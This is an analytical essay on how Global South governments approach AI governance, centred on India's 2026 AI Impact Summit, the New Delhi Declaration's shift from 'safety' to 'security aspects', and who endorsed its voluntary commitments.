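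In April 2025 Rwanda hosted the Global AI Summit on Africa in Kigali, separate from the main summit series. Forty-nine of the African Union's 55 members backed its declaration, according to Brookings' *AI is not Africa's savior*. AI Expo Africa's *Africa Declaration on Artificial Intelligence* (2025) sets out three aims: to use AI to make African economies more competitive, to lead the world in ethical and inclusive adoption, and to develop and govern the technology responsibly. The commitments include computing infrastructure under African control, an "Africa-first" approach to markets, an Africa AI Council and a proposed $60 billion investment fund, according to the NUS Centre for International Law's *Artificial Intelligence & Technology In International Law News Update* (2025). The proposed fund is much larger than anything the main summits have offered Africa.

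Segun and colleagues found little about safety in the Kigali declaration. African leaders drafted it at a summit in Africa, but it dealt mostly with investment and gave the harms that African researchers had been documenting little more attention than catastrophic risk. This complicates the claim that foreign agendas are to blame for the neglect of those harms.

Latin American governments have put more weight on rights. Ministers and senior officials from the region met in Chile in October 2023, just before the Bletchley summit, and issued the Santiago Declaration on AI ethics. Okolo and Raji describe it as a human-rights approach that adopts all ten of UNESCO's principles for AI and calls for the protection of indigenous knowledge. It also treats AI as a driver of development, as the African texts do. Unlike the African Union, the Latin American governments did not sort risks into types.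 They set up a working group to work towards a regional AI council and met again in Uruguay a year later.

Brazil's proposed AI law would require developers to assess a system's risk before putting it on the market, and they could face penalties for violations. Few African countries are close to a law like that, and some Pacific states are further behind. Fiji plans to have a national AI framework by 2027. *The Differentiated Global South* (Cai and Guan, 2026) concludes that the concentration of infrastructure, capital and models in a few countries is itself dividing the Global South. A single "Southern" list of priorities for a summit would have to cover both Brazil, which is deciding how to regulate AI developers, and countries that have hardly any developers.

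### Does safety help or hinder development?

In *AI safety and security can enable innovation in Global Majority countries*, Wiaterek, Perlo and Adan (2025) argue that safety rules can encourage the adoption of AI, though many governments fear the rules will slow it. They reason that people adopt technology they trust and that investors prefer predictable rules. Their main example is M-PESA, the Kenyan mobile-money service, which they say spread because of its institutional backing and strong security. They also describe the harm that neglecting security can cause. A ransomware attack on more than 20 Costa Rican government agencies in 2022 cost the country about 2.4% of its annual GDP, and more capable AI could make such attacks more common.

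The argument is sensible, but the evidence for it is patchy. Wiaterek and colleagues also write that cybercrime cost African countries 10% of their GDP in 2021, or $4.12 billion. These figures can't both be right, since a tenth of Africa's GDP would be hundreds of billions of dollars. M-PESA shows that security can help a payment service grow. It is much less clear that a country gains investment by preparing for a catastrophe that may never happen, or that might start in another country's laboratory. The case is strongest for cybersecurity, where the same spending protects against both ordinary criminals and advanced AI.

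Some African researchers want catastrophic risk near the top of the agenda. At a webinar described in Research ICT Africa's *African perspectives are missing from AI safety*, Darlington Akogo of the health company minoHealth AI presented an experiment in which he prompted an AI agent without safeguards to design toxic substances. He warned that if governments wait for a disaster before acting, they may not get the chance. Scott Timcke of Research ICT Africa agreed that the risks were serious but emphasized that "AI safety without justice is just safety for some."

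A stronger complaint is that talk of existential risk crowds out urgent problems. Segun and colleagues worry, more cautiously, that global governance may overlook AI's social and economic effects as powerful states concentrate on the technical side of safety. The second edition of the responsible AI index offers some support for this. Safety and security was among the fastest-growing areas of policy, and much of the work was on technical safeguards. But only 49 of 135 countries had frameworks on misinformation and violence that AI makes easier.

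But technical safeguards and existential risk are different subjects. The *Global Index for AI Safety* found no government strategy for existential risk in any of its 40 countries, so the subject had hardly displaced other policies by early 2025. It could still have taken up limited time at Bletchley, but it became a much less convincing explanation for the neglect of African priorities after the summits turned to adoption and development. If those priorities still go unfunded, the likelier reason is that compute is expensive and few rich governments have offered to pay for it.

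### Can "safety" cover every harm?

If safety covers electronic waste, lost jobs, hate speech and a model that escapes control, a promise to make AI safe commits a government to very little, and a host can call almost any summit a safety summit. Chesterman's position implies a narrower agenda. He thinks global governance lacks red lines against AI that people cannot control or contain, and rules to ensure that some person, company or state always answers for what a system does. For bias and unsafe products, he thinks it is enough to ensure that existing human rights norms and product liability laws apply.

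The difficulty is enforcing existing laws. Orembo points out that safety rules tend to assume working courts, data protection authorities with real powers, reliable electricity and a press that exposes failures. Without these, someone harmed by a faulty system may have legal rights but no way to enforce them. This is a good answer to the claim that existing law is enough, but a weaker argument for widening the meaning of "safety", because such a country needs judges and regulators whatever the problem is called at a summit.

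The definition of safety affects which countries look competent. In the *Global Index for AI Safety*, which gives weight to safety institutes, safety research and international agreements, the United States came first with 76 out of 100 and Brazil scored 26. In the second edition of the responsible AI index, which gives weight to rights, labour and public services, Brazil scored 63 and the United States 53. A summit that used the second definition could therefore treat Brazil as a country to learn from.

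Orembo's distinction between model risks and deployment risks suggests a way to keep the word "safety" useful. Safety institutes can test for model risks before release. The health ministries, banks and regulators that put systems into use need to check for deployment risks, in local languages. A summit could cover both, with separate commitments for each, so that progress on one could not be counted as progress on the other. Electronic waste would fit under neither heading, and governments could leave it to environmental agreements.

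## India's case for a summit about impact rather than safety

As host of the February 2026 summit, India could choose the agenda, something most Global South governments had only been able to ask for. S. Krishnan, the top civil servant at India's IT ministry, said in an interview at CSIS, a Washington think tank, two months before the summit that India had "tried to move away from the emphasis on safety and other issues" (*Previewing India's AI Impact Summit with MeitY Secretary S. Krishnan*, 2025). Krishnan wanted the summit to focus on what AI could do for human development.

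### The reasons India gave

Krishnan's main argument is that AI lets poorer countries "leapfrog", or skip stages of development that richer countries went through. Many countries did this with telephones, adopting mobile phones without first building much of a landline network. A country with too few doctors could give its doctors AI tools for diagnosis, and Krishnan thinks the same approach could work in schools and government offices. An Atlantic Council article quotes a more urgent version of the argument, that AI is probably the last chance for these countries to "grow rich and prosperous before they grow old".

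Krishnan finds small loans the most obvious use of AI. A vegetable seller in India may have no financial history that a bank would recognise, but her customers pay her by phone, and a bank could use AI to judge from those payments whether she can repay a loan. She is in much the same position as the market trader in Orembo's example. Krishnan and Orembo could both be right, because payment records give the bank better evidence, but the seller still needs somewhere to appeal if the software's assessment is wrong.

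Krishnan also thinks Indians have less to fear from AI. It threatens office work rather than the manual labour that earlier machines replaced, and office jobs are a smaller share of employment in India than in rich countries. This argument is less reassuring for people in India's large software and outsourcing industry, who do office work.

He was responding to an interviewer who had cited a Pew Research Center survey as a sign of Indian optimism. In the survey, 50% of Americans but only 19% of Indians were more concerned than excited about AI in daily life. The figures are right, but they are poor evidence of optimism. *How People Around the World View AI* (Poushter, Fagan and Corichi, 2025) also reports that only 16% of Indians were more excited than concerned, which is the median for the 25 countries surveyed. Another 39% were equally concerned and excited, and about a quarter gave no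 answer. Fewer than half of Indians had heard even a little about AI, so many probably had no settled view.

Not every country in the Global South shares India's low level of concern. In Brazil, 48% were mainly concerned, almost as many as in the United States, while the share was 31% in Kenya and 24% in Nigeria. The survey supports India's government better on regulation, with 89% of Indians trusting their country to regulate AI effectively, against a median of 55%.

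### Three themes and seven working groups

The summit was far larger than Bletchley. *For People, Planet, and Progress* (Singh, Bharadwaj and colleagues, 2026), a collection of essays from the think tank Carnegie India, puts attendance in New Delhi at roughly 600,000. Attendees included 22 heads of state or government, and the site had more than 300 exhibitors. *India's AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration* (Nolan, 2026) reported that some policymakers thought the summit felt more like a trade fair than a diplomatic meeting.

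The government organised the diplomatic work around three themes: people, planet and progress. It called them *sutras*, a Sanskrit word for guiding principles. Seven working groups, or *chakras*, dealt with skills and jobs, inclusion, safe and trusted AI, energy-efficient AI, science, access to AI resources, and social good. About 14 other countries co-chaired the groups with India. Rwanda helped lead the group on skills and jobs, and Brazil and Japan helped lead the one on safe and trusted AI.

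The plan did include safety. IndiaAI, the government's AI programme, wrote in its background note that AI must uphold "the highest standards of safety". It said that poorer countries lack the tools to test models before release, audit algorithms and detect bias, and warned that effective oversight could become a privilege of technologically advanced regions. African researchers make much the same complaint. IndiaAI was less keen on regulation, which it thought might stifle innovation. Krishnan likewise said the government would rely on existing laws and voluntary compliance at home for now.

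### From "safety" to "security aspects"

The text of the New Delhi Declaration published by India's Ministry of External Affairs (2026) does not contain the words "safety", "risk" or "frontier". Singh and colleagues counted 15 references to AI safety in the Bletchley Declaration, 14 in the Seoul text and six in the Paris text.

India's working group on "Safe and Trusted AI" corresponds to a section of the declaration headed "Secure and Trusted AI". The group had proposed an "AI Safety Commons", according to Singh and colleagues, and the declaration has a "Trusted AI Commons". One sentence in the declaration seems to be a milder version of one from Bletchley. In 2023 governments affirmed that deepening their understanding of the potential risks of frontier AI was "especially urgent". In 2026 they noted that "deepening our understanding of the potential security aspects remains important".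 They did not define "security aspects", which could cover anything from hackers stealing a model to terrorists using one.

The New Delhi commitments are also weaker than Bletchley's. The signatories mostly "recognize" or "take note of" things, whereas those at Bletchley "resolve" to act. The word "voluntary" appears ten times in the short New Delhi text.

The governments also left everyday harms out of the New Delhi Declaration. The Bletchley Declaration mentions human rights, fairness, privacy and bias, but none of these words appears in the New Delhi text. African researchers had asked for a definition of safety wide enough to include such harms, so this was not the text they wanted either. They did get more on access, as the first of the declaration's seven sections is about making AI resources affordable. Other sections cover retraining workers and AI's growing demand for energy.

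It isn't clear who removed "safety" or why, but a plausible reason is that they wanted more signatures. The United States and the UK had refused to sign the Paris statement, and both had since dropped "safety" from the names of their AI institutes. The British one is now the AI Security Institute. Both governments endorsed the New Delhi text, as did the rest of the G7, China and Russia. Singh and colleagues regard this as a success for India in balancing rival approaches. It was a diplomatic success, but the text required very little of the governments that endorsed it. Michael Kratsios, the White House's science and technology adviser, rejected global governance of AI in his speech at the summit, and his government still endorsed the declaration.

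### What the products require, and who pays

Indian officials wanted the summit to produce things that countries could use. Of its products, the Charter for the Democratic Diffusion of AI, a framework for sharing AI resources and supporting local innovation, deals most directly with access. CPPR's *India AI Summit*, a commentary from an Indian think tank, counts 22 countries as signatories, while Singh and colleagues count 25 countries and international organisations. The declaration describes the charter as voluntary and non-binding and attaches no money or chips to it.

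Krishnan offered India's method of providing compute as an example for other countries. The government agrees a price with private data centres and subsidises the start-ups, researchers and students who use them, so it does not have to build its own. But this is part of a programme worth about $1.25 billion, a large sum for most African governments.

The Trusted AI Commons will be an online collection of tests, benchmarks and auditing tools, meant especially for countries that cannot afford to develop their own. CPPR reports that 22 countries and UNICEF have endorsed it, including Brazil, Nigeria and the UK but not the United States. India will host a small secretariat. Contributing will be voluntary, and nobody will have to use the tools or publish the results.

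Balaraman Ravindran, a computer scientist at IIT Madras who chaired the safety working group, told Carnegie India that the Commons did not receive enough money to develop its own tools, so for now it will only collect other people's (Singh and Ravindran (2026), in *Did India's AI Summit Get Safety Right?*). That still has some value, since a health ministry could find a ready-made test of a medical chatbot if someone has already written one in the right language.

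His group also produced a guidance note on AI governance, which 22 countries endorsed. It lists issues that a national policy should address, such as access to compute, and leaves each government to decide what to do about them. Ravindran said that almost none of those countries would have supported a prescriptive note.

A separate collection, the Global AI Impact Commons, describes AI projects that have worked, with their costs and staffing. One is Adalat AI, a system for Indian courtrooms that is now being tested in African countries with a similar legal tradition. Carnegie India helped create the collection, so its scholars are not neutral, but they make a good criticism that it should include projects that failed. A ministry deciding what to buy needs to know about those too.

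Thirteen companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and India's Sarvam AI, signed the New Delhi Frontier AI Impact Commitments. They promised to publish anonymised data on how people use their systems, which should help governments see how AI is affecting jobs. They also promised to test their models better in underrepresented languages and cultures, which addresses the kind of failure in Orembo's example of the mistranslated prescription. *A Multilingual Paradigm for AI Created by All, for All* (Bhatia, Wisniak and colleagues, 2026) calls the language promise the first of its kind and credits years of research and advocacy for it.

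The New Delhi commitments are voluntary, and two companies declined to sign them. South Centre's *Leading Global AI Governance from Outcomes to Impact* (2026) recommends that signatories report their progress through existing channels such as the Hiroshima AI Process, a voluntary reporting scheme. Although the commitments have "frontier" in their name, they deal with usage and languages, not with managing risk as the Seoul commitments did.

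The large sums at the summit were for India. Its electronics minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, expected more than $200 billion of investment in AI and related technology within two years. That timetable looks optimistic, because the two biggest pledges are Reliance's $110 billion over seven years and Adani's $100 billion by 2035. Guterres used the summit to ask for a $3 billion fund for skills, data and affordable compute in developing countries, less than 2% of what Vaishnaw expected India to attract.

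India's investments will also test the "planet" theme. Singh and colleagues estimate that Indian data centres' water consumption will rise from 150 billion litres in 2025 to 358 billion in 2030. Most of the centres are in cities already short of water. India has signed the summit's voluntary principles on efficient AI, but it has no national policy governing how companies build and run data centres.

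### Was safety dropped?

Mark Brakel of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on the dangers of advanced AI, told Nolan that people in New Delhi had discussed child safety, national security and loss of control more urgently than ever, but that these risks "didn't make it to the official outcome". The computer scientist Stuart Russell was glad that companies had made any commitments and hoped binding international agreements would follow.

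Brakel is right about the declaration but only partly right about the summit's other outputs, since IndiaAI's *Key Outcomes* includes a document on AI and child safety.

Ravindran rejects the charge. He estimated that more than 60% of the summit's events and discussions were about "access, safety, cross-border collaboration, and related matters". The figure is a poor measure of attention to safety, because a session on cheaper chips would count as access. Carnegie India's summary of the interview gives the three subjects as safety, trust and cross-border collaboration, which makes the figure sound more relevant than it is. Ravindran believes that all these subjects contribute to safe AI, and he also counts job losses as a safety issue, but almost any summit would do well on a definition that broad. His working group's plan for sharing safety tests is better evidence for his case, and companies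 including Google, OpenAI and Anthropic supported the idea.

He also defends the decision not to lead with existential risk. He argues that AI could give people in the Global South better health care, schooling and public services, and that it would be wrong to open that conversation by telling them about a "0.0001 percent existential risk". His argument depends heavily on that number, which he gave without a source and perhaps only as a figure of speech. Few governments would delay a useful medical tool over a one-in-a-million risk. But if the risk is several per cent, people in poor countries face it along with everyone else, regardless of what is discussed at a summit.

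His argument is also about what to discuss first, so it does not justify leaving out catastrophic harm. The Bletchley signatories began with AI's benefits and still went on to discuss that harm.

The risks have come to look more serious since the summit. By June, when Ravindran gave the interview, new models could find software weaknesses on their own and carry out several steps of an attack. He said people had not expected this and called it alarming "if we are complacent", especially as some openly available models also seemed to have significant capabilities. He did not think it catastrophic, because defenders can use the same models to find and repair weaknesses first. He expects programmers will soon test all new code this way.

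The difficulty for India, he said, is that it would have to rely on somebody else's model. Indian developers had concentrated on other uses of AI, and he wasn't sure their models could do the job. The most capable systems belong to companies in two countries, and he expects governments to control who gets access to them. He would like India to become the third such country, or at least to use its huge market to bargain for access, but admitted he had no good answer. These remarks weaken the case for treating frontier risk as a distraction from the South's priorities. India needs access to the best models partly because of what those models can do to its software, and a declaration that doesn't mention frontier AI does little to help it ask for that access.

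### Did India speak for the South?

The South Centre, an intergovernmental think tank of developing countries, thinks the summit put their concerns at the centre of the global agenda. But Lillian Nalwoga of CIPESA, an African digital policy organisation, counted only 11 African countries among the endorsers and suggested that India had either consulted Africans too little or chosen an agenda that did not suit them.

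The official list has 92 names: 90 countries, the European Union and IFAD, a UN agency that funds farming projects. Twelve of the countries are African: Botswana, Egypt, Ethiopia, Gambia, Kenya, Mauritius, Morocco, Mozambique, Rwanda, Senegal, Seychelles and Tanzania. Nalwoga may have used an earlier list, since Daily Sabah's *Global summit urges ‘secure, trustworthy’ AI but offers no binding steps* (2026) reported only 86 countries at first. The difference hardly matters, because all 27 members of the European Union endorsed the first declaration from a summit in the Global South, while fewer than a quarter of Africa's states did. Far more African states had backed the Kigali declaration ten months earlier.

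Nigeria and South Africa are both missing from the list of signatories. Nigeria was probably not rejecting India's approach, because it endorsed the Trusted AI Commons. It is unclear how many African governments attended but chose not to sign, because Nalwoga treats the 92 signatories as the countries that attended, while The Pioneer's *81 nations back New Delhi Declaration on AI* puts attendance at about 118. Togo sent a minister but is not on the list. Some governments may have lacked the money or staff to take part, a problem Nalwoga mentions. Still, only two African heads of state came, from the small Indian Ocean island countries of Mauritius and Seychelles.

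Outside Africa, Argentina, Malaysia, Thailand and Vietnam also did not endorse the declaration. India can fairly claim to have brought in far more of the Global South than Britain did, since four times as many African countries endorsed its declaration as endorsed the one at Bletchley, but it is far from having a mandate to speak for the whole Global South.

Other critics think India gave too much to the United States and its companies. During the summit, India joined Pax Silica, an American-led alliance on chip supply chains that aims to counter China's AI efforts. *What the India AI Summit Leader's Declaration Means for the Future* (Chandrasekhar and Ávila, 2026) calls this a stark example of Southern countries offering their resources and access to their populations to help scale AI. Singh and colleagues say India is pursuing a "third way" between the major AI powers. CPPR places India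 closer to the American position than the European one because it stresses opportunity and avoids binding rules, though it gives more weight to social needs than Washington does.

Company executives also had better access than campaigners. CPPR notes that heads of state and chief executives had prominent forums, including a leaders' plenary and a round table for the executives, while civil society, trade union leaders and human rights defenders had nothing comparable. Nalwoga makes the same complaint about access for African civil society, academics and business leaders. South Centre responds that more than half a million people attended, including students and start-ups, and that the summit let a wide range of groups put their views to leaders. But attending the exhibition gives people much less influence than taking part in the talks where governments settle the text.

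Ravindran points out that no companies sat on his working group, which is a fair reply to the suspicion that industry wrote its documents. But its members were all governments and international organisations, so campaigners had no seat either. As another way to take part, research institutes and civil society groups, mostly from the Global South, have since formed their own research network on trustworthy AI. They launched it at the summit with IndiaAI's approval but without any government's backing.
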